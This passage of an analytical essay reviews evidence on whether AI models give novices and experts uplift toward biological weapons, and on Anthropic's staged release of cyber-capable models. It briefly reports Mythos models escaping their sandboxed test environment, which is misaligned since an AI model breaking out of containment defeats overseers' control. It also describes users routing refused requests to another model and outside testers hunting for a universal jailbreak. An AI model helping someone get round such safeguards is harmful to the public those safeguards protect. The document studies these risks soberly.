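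Both intervals happen to end at 2.62, but this one is for a typical single task and the earlier one is for finishing the whole core sequence. The claim that the trial excludes effects larger than about 2.6-fold is based on the upper end of the single-task interval. That claim is reasonable for novices using mid-2025 models under these conditions, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

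The clearest sign that AI helped is in participants' partial progress. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the step. The exception was the final step of assembling DNA. The count of 21 overstates the strength of the evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead shows up repeatedly. In a statistical model that allows for this, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

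AI therefore seems to have helped more people start the work without helping more of them finish it. That benefits an ordinary student, but someone trying to make a weapon fails unless they finish. A person who gets further may still be more likely to finish if they have more than eight weeks.

### Bad advice as well as unpractised hands

A natural interpretation of the trial is that the models gave adequate instructions but the novices couldn't carry them out. Some of the participants' experience fits this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because watching someone do a delicate procedure teaches more than reading about it. Over the eight weeks, the AI group also became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

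But the models also gave a lot of bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), after researchers from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND went through the participants' conversations and notebooks. Their analysis concentrates on one part of the DNA task, choosing the right materials and a suitable method before starting, which requires no manual skill and can be done entirely at a computer.

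Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 members of the AI group had gone into their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis suggested more failure at the bench, with a success rate of 12 out of 56 (21%), because it counted everyone in the group who had requested the right materials. Many of those 56 had also requested wrong materials, and then used those instead.

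The original analysis counted 44 people as failing at the bench after a correct start, but 27 of them had a faulty plan and may have failed because of it. Some of those 27 would no doubt have failed at the bench anyway. The 29 people with a sound plan may also have been more able than the rest, in which case their 41% success rate is too high to expect from everybody. Seventeen of the 29 still didn't succeed, so a lack of laboratory skill, time or luck remained a serious obstacle.

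Better models should affect the two obstacles differently. They can certainly give better advice, but nobody knows how much they can help people with poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes found in their study, and cope much better with badly written questions than the 2025 models did. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift. That prediction is well founded but still needs a trial, because they tested the newer models' advice and not people following it.

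The novices may also have used the models poorly. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture, although a photograph might have been the easiest way to show a model what had gone wrong. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, were not noticeably more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is evidence against the idea that the others only needed to use AI more, though more skilful use might have helped them.

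### Much larger gains at a computer

In a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on difficult biology problems as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), gave 57 novices problems to solve at a computer. Some were multiple-choice questions, while the most involved tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

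Novices with AI beat experts who had the internet but no AI on three of the four question sets for which experts' scores were available. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time, so the comparison may favour the novices.

The figure of 4.16 is probably not a plain ratio of average scores, because the largest rise reported for any one set of questions is about fourfold. It may be a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If so, and if novices without AI got 20% of answers right, those with AI would get 51%, about two and a half times as many. That is still a large gain, but 4.16 may not be directly comparable with Active Site's 1.42.

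The study is also smaller than it looks. Only ten people answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each. Even so, the lower bound of the interval is 2.63, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

These two studies could both be right, even though their results differ. Newer technology doesn't explain the gap, because both used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Safety filters don't explain it either, because Active Site had turned them off and most of Scale AI's participants reported little trouble getting information despite them.

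The studies measured different things. The computer-based study gave participants written questions and counted a correct answer as success, while the laboratory study gave them a goal and left them to work out what to ask. One mistake in weeks of laboratory work could ruin the result. Scale AI says people would still need to turn any knowledge from its study into real-world action.

An invented example shows how a large gain in knowledge can add little to the chance of finishing a project. Suppose a project has three stages, and a novice has a 40% chance of getting through each. The chance of completing all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, close to the rate in Active Site's internet group. If AI raises the chance at one stage to 80% and doesn't help with the others, the overall chance doubles to 12.8%. Active Site's trial would probably have missed an improvement of that size. If the model's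 advice at that stage is wrong, as it often was in the DNA task, the gain disappears.

The two studies agree that novices don't get the full value of the models' answers. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often scored higher by themselves than novices did with their help. This loss occurred even on written questions, and laboratory work creates many more chances for it.

### What AISI found

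AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers models released up to October 2025, so its biology results apply to roughly the same generation of models as the other two studies.

AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions about planning experiments, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38%. The best models scored up to 60% higher, which implies a score of about 61%. On questions about fixing failed experiments, experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, which implies about 83%.

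Models had more mixed results designing a *plasmid*, a small ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. They could find the necessary genetic sequences in online databases, even when AISI did not tell them which ones to look for. But they struggled to produce a complete design, making errors such as joining the pieces in the wrong order. This failure involved only computer work, and it resembles the poor advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the trial's DNA task.

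AISI also found that non-experts who used frontier models to write instructions for a virology procedure had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible set compared with people using only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is close to Scale AI's figure, and both measure performance on written tasks.

One AISI finding seems to conflict with Active Site's. AISI says that in its internal studies, novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Active Site found no clear link between use and success. AISI gave no numbers and did not say how novices without AI performed, and its list of posts included no fuller account by late November 2026. Keen or able people may also use AI more, so the link wouldn't prove that AI caused the success. Until AISI publishes the details, Active Site's trial should carry much more weight.

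Earlier laboratory experiments are too small to show whether AI helps. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) compared two groups of five people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which lists the published studies, says the result showed a trend in favour of AI but the study had too few people. It also lists an Anthropic laboratory study with eight participants that found no evidence of uplift.

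### Newer models

No published laboratory trial seems to have tested novices using 2026 models. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because the models in Active Site's trial are more than a year old, and models such as GPT-6 Astra are far stronger at most things.

After Parry and colleagues told them the 2025 results, the forecasters expected little change. Their median prediction for the AI group in a 2026 repeat was 7%, rising to 11% in 2030. They had greatly overestimated AI the first time, which may have made them more cautious. They also made these predictions before SecureBio and RAND showed how much of the failure came from bad advice.

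Studies of computer-based work give some reason to expect AI to help more. According to the same list of studies, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students in 2024 and found at most a mild benefit, which was not statistically significant. By mid-2025, participants in studies by Scale AI and AISI were getting large benefits. AI help with written work has clearly become much more useful, though the tasks differed between studies, so the results don't show a clean trend.

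When tested without human partners, the newest models still have trouble with whole projects. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) tested frontier models on planning work with DNA. The models could handle many of the individual steps but did not reliably combine them into a complete, workable plan. Failed plans were usually near misses. They typically looked complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knew the subject would notice the mistakes, which is a particular problem for novices.

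Choosing what to do next is also hard for models. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from laboratory records, gave AI agents the evidence the scientists had at the time and asked them to choose the next experiment. Their company, Gamow Labs, scored the answers against what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. A laboratory's decision isn't always the best one, so a model could lose marks for a good idea. But the agents interpreted earlier results well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they had failed to use.

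OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. Older tests often used images chosen for scientific papers, which are clearer than most of what people see in a laboratory. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short.

These weaknesses would matter less to someone with training. A biologist can spot a near miss or supply the one-sentence hint, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with even basic university training may benefit more than novices. Active Site's trial can't test this, and its participants' half-finished projects are weak evidence of what a competent biologist could finish with the same help. The trial also supplied the laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But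 it banned participants from studying at home, which an attacker would be free to do.

In METR's post, one of the trial's senior authors calls for work to begin now on trials with experts. These would be harder to run because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define. The author also wants a laboratory trial about every six months. The first cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out during it.

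Repeating Active Site's trial with the same design would again involve too few participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need at least 500 people, more than three times as many as Active Site recruited. Giving participants more time or somewhat easier tasks would be cheaper than recruiting that many, because more of them would finish and each completion would give the researchers useful data.

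## How likely an AI-assisted biological attack is

Active Site's trial tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work, which is only part of what a biological attack requires. An attacker needs a motive, the knowledge to choose a workable plan, the practical skill to follow it, suitable materials and equipment, and a way to deliver the biological agent to victims. AI mostly supplies knowledge, so how much it adds depends on which of the other needs an attacker can already meet.

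### Three kinds of attacker

A novice acting alone has the intent to carry out an attack but few of the skills or materials. AI can answer the novice's questions at any hour and help with planning, but it can't supply practical laboratory skill, and the novice would still have to obtain materials without raising suspicion. In the trial, AI made no detectable difference to how many novices finished the core tasks.

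A trained scientist, or a small group that includes one, starts with much of the skill and may already have a laboratory. They are more likely to lack expertise outside their speciality. Without AI, they would have to recruit someone who has it, and anyone they approached might go to the police. A model good enough to replace that recruit would save them time and spare them that risk. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons describes this kind of help.

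A state can hire the experts and build the laboratories for a biological weapons programme. AI might speed up the work, or let a poor state attempt what only a rich one could afford before. But AI does little to weaken two reasons for leaders to hold back. The Biological Weapons Convention bars countries from making, stockpiling or using these weapons, as EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) notes, and a contagious disease could spread back to the attacking country and kill its own people.

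### When one step gets easier

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a determined novice has a 10% chance of getting the necessary knowledge, 10% of acquiring the skill, 10% of obtaining the materials and 20% of delivering the weapon. If success at one step doesn't change the odds of another, the chance of completing all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02%.

If AI doubles the chance of getting the knowledge, the total doubles to 0.04%, and the novice would still fail 2,499 times out of 2,500. Even a perfect adviser, who raised the knowledge step to 100%, would bring the total to only 0.2%. After that, the total can rise only if another step becomes easier. If AI doubled the chance at all four steps, the total would rise 16-fold, from 0.02% to 0.32%.

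The same help is worth much more to someone who can already manage the other steps. This table adds an equally determined scientist, again with invented numbers:

| Step | Novice | Novice with AI | Scientist | Scientist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 10% | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| Skill | 10% | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Materials | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Delivery | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| All four | 0.02% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 4.8% |

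AI doubles the total for both people, adding 0.02 percentage points for the novice and 2.4 for the scientist. On these numbers, giving AI to one determined scientist adds as much risk as giving it to 120 determined novices. The ratio would change with other numbers, but any plausible choice would show AI adding more risk for the scientist, so a trial of novices can miss much of the danger.

The steps in a real attack aren't independent either. Suppose that in a population of 1,000, 100 people have the skill and 100 could get the materials. If the two were unrelated, about 10 people would have both. But people who work in laboratories tend to have both, and if the two groups were the same people, all 100 would have both. Multiplying the average chances would then underestimate the number of capable people tenfold.

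### When more people try

AI could also raise the risk by persuading more people that an attack is worth attempting. If *n* people try separately and each has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With the novice's invented figures, that gives:

| People trying | Chance for each | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
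| 10 | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 3.9% |

A tenfold increase in attempts would make a successful attack more likely than a doubling of each person's chance of success would, and the two effects multiply. This is the best argument for worrying about novices, because they far outnumber virologists.

The calculation probably exaggerates how much the risk grows as more people attempt an attack. People who try only because a chatbot made it look easy are likely to be less committed than those who would have tried anyway, so the average chance of success should fall as more people try. Each extra attempt also gives suppliers, neighbours and the police another opportunity to notice something.

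Even a small chance of an attack matters, because the harm could be so large. If a successful attack killed 7 million people, the number of COVID-19 deaths that countries reported, then a rise in its probability from 0.2% to 0.4% would mean 14,000 more deaths on average. This is close to a worst case, since most successful attacks would kill far fewer people. People can therefore agree that an attack is very unlikely and still disagree about how much to spend on preventing one.

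### Five cases at Anthropic

Nobody knows the true values of these probabilities, but AI companies can see some of what people ask their models to do. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which people had used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. It said it knew of no private company that had previously published such evidence about its own platform.

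| Subject of the research | Who the user appeared to be | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain | Virologists planning work at a military institute | Anthropic's filter blocked the original requests; Claude later helped to edit research documents |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | A researcher in a credible institution | Mostly clerical help with data, planning and writing |
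| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox | A researcher at a state-linked laboratory | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| Venom toxins | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Helped to build a catalogue of toxins and a tool for designing new molecules |
| Redesigned toxins | A researcher in a national programme | Helped with the research and with progress reports |

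Anthropic calls the five working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. None of them looks like a terrorist or a lone novice. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying the scientists could endanger them.

The first two cases involved *gain-of-function* research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. Scientists do this work to learn which natural changes in a virus they should watch for, but it can also produce a more dangerous virus. The bird flu case is worrying because the infection has killed roughly half the people known to have caught it but so far does not spread efficiently between people. The researcher's plans were at a very early stage, but Anthropic thought the group probably had physical access to virus samples.

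In the other three cases, the stated purposes were mostly medical. The orthopoxvirus application proposed to study how to weaken a virus, and the venom researcher was looking for painkillers and antidepressants. Both projects could also produce knowledge that helps someone cause harm. Medical and harmful uses can be closely linked. Several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, for example, and doctors now use tiny doses of it to treat migraines.

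### Why nobody could establish intent

A scientist developing a vaccine and a scientist developing a weapon may ask a model many of the same questions. Someone with bad intentions can give a respectable reason for asking, so Anthropic thinks openly malicious requests tend to come from unsophisticated people. Scientists working on a weapon may not know the purpose of their work. Most of the thousands of people who worked for Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

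Some of the behaviour in the five cases was suspicious. The researcher redesigning toxins told Claude to describe certain toxins and viral proteins vaguely in progress reports. After Anthropic's first round of bans, documents from the chikungunya project emphasised that the changes to the virus removed functions, although the original proposal had been to add them.

All the users had also hidden their locations. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in their countries, so even a cancer researcher there would have to do the same to use it. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

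McPhillips's news article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, blurred this point by describing all 35 cases as involving potentially concerning activity. Its headline also overstates what Anthropic's filters did, because they let the work through in the last three cases. Anthropic had built the filters mainly to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, but these three cases involved experts studying something else.

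Anthropic banned the accounts it had found and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. In the chikungunya case, it also informed government authorities and other AI companies. The operator of the service the virologists were using was back within days. The operator had already arranged for another company's model to answer requests that Claude would refuse, so Anthropic's refusals sent some of the work to that model without stopping it.

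The bird flu case turned out better because Anthropic's filters kept the researcher on its weakest models. Anthropic thinks these gave far less help than its best models would have. It concluded that the five cases were evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude" but of dual-use research by scientists linked to worrying states, who routinely get round its restrictions. That conclusion seems about right. The cases show that trained people with state backing want frontier models for sensitive biology, but they are almost no evidence of how many people want to start an epidemic.

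Anthropic's case studies also can't show how rare novices are, because Anthropic picked its most notable cases. A novice whose requests the filter refused on the first day would not have been notable enough to include.

### Scientists who are alarmed

Tom Inglesby directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a US research centre on epidemics and biological threats. He wants the most powerful models reviewed for serious national security risks, and thinks the public needs to know that these reviews are happening. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, quoted him alongside a warning from researchers at Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford and other universities about specialised models trained on biological data, which developers often release without basic safety assessments.

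In August 2026, a team at Stanford reported using such a model to design a synthetic virus. Bettelheim and Owens describe it as the first time anyone had used generative AI to create an organism not seen in nature. The result makes it harder to argue that AI can only repeat what is already in textbooks. But the researchers were specialists at a leading university, so their result is not evidence of what a beginner could do with the same software.

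The same article covers a September survey of over 100 national security experts by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Seventy per cent believed AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years. They thought the main danger was that AI lowers the barrier for less-skilled attackers and states, and worried more about pandemics than chemical attacks.

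The 70% is the share of experts who expect an increase in risk, not the probability of an attack. An expert who thought the yearly risk had gone from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000 could have answered yes. The figure also combines experts who think the risk has already risen with those who only expect it to. Experts can also forecast badly in this area, as virologists did when they greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in Active Site's trial.

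### The case for doubt

Katelyn Jetelina, an epidemiologist, makes the sceptical case in an article that Portside reposted as *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026). She accepts that AI speeds up reading, planning and some kinds of design, which used to take years of training or a well-funded laboratory. But somebody still has to grow, modify and handle a dangerous organism, and she expects that physical work to remain necessary for the foreseeable future. She describes all five of Anthropic's cases as "sped-up knowledge".

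This argument is strong because, as the invented numbers above illustrate, better advice soon stops making much difference if skill and materials hold an attacker back. In experiments, novices with AI got further through many tasks but did not finish more often, which fits the argument. Someone planning an attack would also have to work in secret and could not safely ask a colleague why something had gone wrong.

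Jetelina also argues that viruses tend to be very deadly or very contagious, but rarely both. Ebola can kill up to 90% of the people it infects but spreads only through close contact, while measles spreads extremely easily but kills a much smaller share. She says this trade-off is very hard to overcome, though not impossible.

The trade-off is a good reason to doubt the most extreme scenarios, in which an engineered disease wipes out humanity. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a smaller catastrophe. COVID-19 killed only a small fraction of the people it infected, but it infected so many that millions died. An attacker who accepted the trade-off could still do enormous damage.

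Jetelina introduces the five cases as evidence that people are already trying to use AI to do harm, which Anthropic was careful not to claim. Her argument is a little stronger without that claim, because if the five were ordinary scientists, there is even less evidence of would-be attackers using AI.

She also lists what nobody knows, including how much of the difficulty of making a dangerous pathogen comes from knowledge and how much from laboratory skill, equipment and time for repeated attempts. Much of the disagreement about AI and biological weapons is over this question. Even superb models would add little risk if knowledge is a small part of the difficulty, but the risk could rise quickly as models improve if it is a large part.

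### Why trained scientists may gain more

The sceptics' argument is mostly about novices. A working virologist already has practical skills and may have legal access to a laboratory, so the barriers that hinder a beginner are much lower. The remaining problems are more likely to be ones a model can help with, such as a gap in knowledge or a plan that needs checking. Experts are also better able to spot the kind of bad advice that misled novices in Active Site's trial.

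Models have also improved in ways that suit experts. Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly far from able to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research, but it can no longer say this about its current models. It has therefore put stronger restrictions on recent models such as Claude Fable 5. This doesn't show that current models can give such help, and no published trial has measured how much a frontier model helps trained biologists in a laboratory.

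The orthopoxvirus case suggests what that help might look like. Claude Opus 5 produced the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistical plans and fallback strategies for the grant application, which might have taken a researcher weeks. But an application is only a plan, and an expert who could have written it anyway has saved time without gaining a new ability. The extra danger comes mainly from experts who could not have managed without the model, and nobody knows how many there are.

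Probably very few experts would want to carry out an attack, since people who spend years studying disease seldom want to cause it. AI might therefore raise their chance of success considerably while the total risk from them stayed low. But one such expert could be enough to cause a disaster, and a model that could replace several specialists would let that person work alone.

### The warning from MI5

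On 13 October 2026, Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, gave his annual speech on threats. According to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), he said the greatest concern about the misuse of AI was terrorists developing biological weapons or even creating new pathogens. Altman had said much the same in April.

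CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reports that McCallum described AI as "already supercharging" some threats, especially in cybersecurity, but said its potential to help make biological weapons had not yet been realised. Like Altman, he thought the cyber threat had come first.

Part of his concern was that AI could give a "capability uplift" to attackers of "comparatively low sophistication" unless governments put effective guardrails in place. The national security experts in the September survey agreed, but neither Active Site's trial nor Anthropic's five cases provide much support for this view.

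McCallum may have had good reasons that he couldn't share, because MI5 sees plots that the public never hears about. According to Reuters, he said MI5 had caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods. This supports the premise that violent people will use AI if they think it will help, but Reuters' summary does not connect those people with biology. Without the secret evidence, his warning shows how seriously MI5 takes the threat but gives little idea of its size.

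McCallum announced a new AI Threat Assessment Centre, which is based at MI5 and, according to EconoTimes, draws on AISI and other agencies. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the UK's foreign intelligence service, MI6, also warned at a conference in Qatar on 5 December that rogue actors may use AI to develop chemical, biological and autonomous weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI6 Chief Warns AI May Help Rogue Actors Develop Chemical Weapons* (2026). As agencies of the same government, MI5 and MI6 probably share much of their intelligence, so Metreweli's warning adds little to McCallum's.

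The absence of an attack so far is only limited evidence that the risk is low. People have had ChatGPT for four years. If the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack had been 1% in each of those years, the chance of seeing no attack would have been 96%. Even at 20% a year, it would have been 41%. Four years without an attack are therefore decent evidence that such attacks aren't about to become common, but they aren't enough to establish whether the yearly risk is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. They are also little evidence about the next four years, when the people trying will have much better models.

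## Holding back a model and giving defenders first access

A developer's earliest chance to limit misuse is before it releases a model. In cybersecurity, the same ability helps attackers and defenders, so defenders who get early access to a model can find and patch flaws before attackers have one as capable.

Suppose defenders get a new model on day 0 and attackers get an equally good one on day 150. The defenders' model finds a flaw on day 10, programmers fix it by day 40, and most users have installed the fix by day 100, 50 days before attackers get their model. But if nobody reads the report of the flaw for 120 days, the fix isn't ready until day 160 and most users stay exposed until day 220.

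Holding back a model works only if rivals take long enough to catch up, the people with early access maintain the most important software, and fixes reach users in time. Anthropic has been trying this since April 2026, and fixes have been the hardest part.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it did not plan to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Under the programme described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven outside organisations would use the model to find and fix flaws, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Besides the credits for using the model, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. (Open-source software is software whose code anyone can read and reuse, and volunteers maintain much of it.)

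Anthropic's examples show why giving defenders early access was urgent. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem. Maintainers had patched both flaws before the announcement. Anthropic picked these cases because they were striking, but they show that old, heavily tested software can still contain serious flaws that somebody with a better tool could find.

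In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, health care and communications, from more than 15 countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

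A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic said it had the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which had its cyber safeguards lifted and went only to Glasswing partners. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. They pass anything they flag to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

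Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic had gone in under three months from saying no existing safeguards were good enough to offering a public version. As late as 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it and, as far as it knew, all other developers "have yet to develop" safeguards strong enough for a general release. It may have finished the safeguards that week, or it may have accepted less robust ones than it had described.

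The test results at launch were good but incomplete. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets round the safeguards on almost any request, and found none, but AISI made progress towards one in a short trial.

The US government was also dissatisfied, and in mid-June it imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic suspended access to them. Bove (2026) reported that Fable 5 was available again on 1 July. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more closely with officials.

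With Fable 5, Anthropic gave the public most of the model's abilities but still restricted its hacking skills. That restriction has no fixed end date, but it lasts only as long as the classifiers work.

Since then, Anthropic has widened access in two ways. One is to give people the model's results without letting them instruct it directly. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but can't ask the model to build an exploit.

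The other is a set of access tiers that Anthropic introduced on 6 October. This table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Number of users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, checking suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
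| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, including building exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None; the US government helps to review each case |

Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. Every tier includes Mythos models, including the newest, Mythos 5.2. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic found this model better at discovering flaws and less likely to break out of its test environment. In April only about 50 organisations could use a Mythos model. By November an independent researcher with a paid account and a passport could apply, though the safeguards remain stricter in the lower tiers.

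### From 6,202 suspected flaws to 75 patches

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May gives the results for the most serious flaws:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked them | 1,752 |
| The checkers found they were real | 1,587 |
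| The checkers agreed they were high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported them to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched them | 75 |

Six independent security firms did nearly all the checking. They found that 90.6% of the flaws they examined were real, but they gave a lower severity rating to almost a third of the real ones. This left 62.4% of the checked flaws as both real and serious. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 flaws and estimated that nearly 3,900 were serious. This assumes that the unchecked flaws are like the checked ones, so the true number is lower if the firms started with the most convincing reports.

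The 530 reported flaws in the table include 175 that no person had checked. Some maintainers had asked for findings straight away, so Anthropic sent them 1,129 unchecked ones, of which Claude rated 175 high or critical. Dividing 530 by the 1,094 confirmed flaws therefore does not give the share of confirmed flaws that Anthropic had reported.

Only the other 355 had been checked, so Anthropic had reported roughly a third of its 1,094 confirmed serious flaws. It said another 827 were waiting to be reported. The two figures add up to 1,182, slightly more than 1,094, probably because Anthropic used maintainers' severity ratings for some flaws and the security firms' ratings for others.

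The numbers fall mostly at the steps that people have to do. A model can scan code continuously, but someone must then reproduce each flaw, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. A maintainer must then design a patch, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. People had checked only 28% of the suspected flaws, and maintainers had patched only 14% of those reported. Some maintainers, already flooded with poor AI-generated reports, asked Anthropic to slow down.

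The figure of 75 makes maintainers look slower to fix flaws than they were. Anthropic normally gave them 90 days before it published a flaw, and much of that time remained. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing the fix. Still, Anthropic accepted that the low number reflected a real problem, and that the company was adding work to an overloaded system.

Repairs went much faster when organisations were fixing their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These organisations had paid staff and did not have to explain each flaw to an outside volunteer. A head start therefore helps Firefox more than it helps a small open-source library that thousands of companies use but nobody is paid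 to maintain.

### What had changed by November

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard, most recently for 2 November. The totals cover flaws of every severity and include findings by other Claude models, so they can't be compared with the 530 reports and 75 patches above. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* gives the matching figures from May.

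| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws that checkers confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%. But reports arrived much faster than patches, so the number still open tripled. Maintainers produced 532 patches in 164 days, a little over three a day. At that rate the 4,458 open reports would take nearly four years to clear, even if Anthropic sent no more.

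The real backlog is probably smaller. Nobody had independently checked 3,225 of the 5,087 reports before Anthropic sent them, so some will be false alarms. Maintainers will decide that others are real but not worth fixing. On the other hand, the count includes a patch once maintainers publish it, and users may not have installed it.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, is much harsher. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results "a staggering failure". Garrity counted only 217 fixes because he used the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of individual findings, while Anthropic's total of 629 is meant to cover every fix it knows about. His count is probably too low, since he also found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

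He also found that attackers are known to have exploited only 2 of those 442 flaws. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but it could equally mean that maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers got to them, which is the purpose of giving defenders a head start.

Garrity also found that Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates by November, compared with two in September. A finding is a duplicate if somebody else had already found the flaw or if Anthropic had counted it twice. If most of the duplicates are flaws that others found first, Mythos is less special than Anthropic suggested, but repairing the flaws is more urgent because attackers could find them too.

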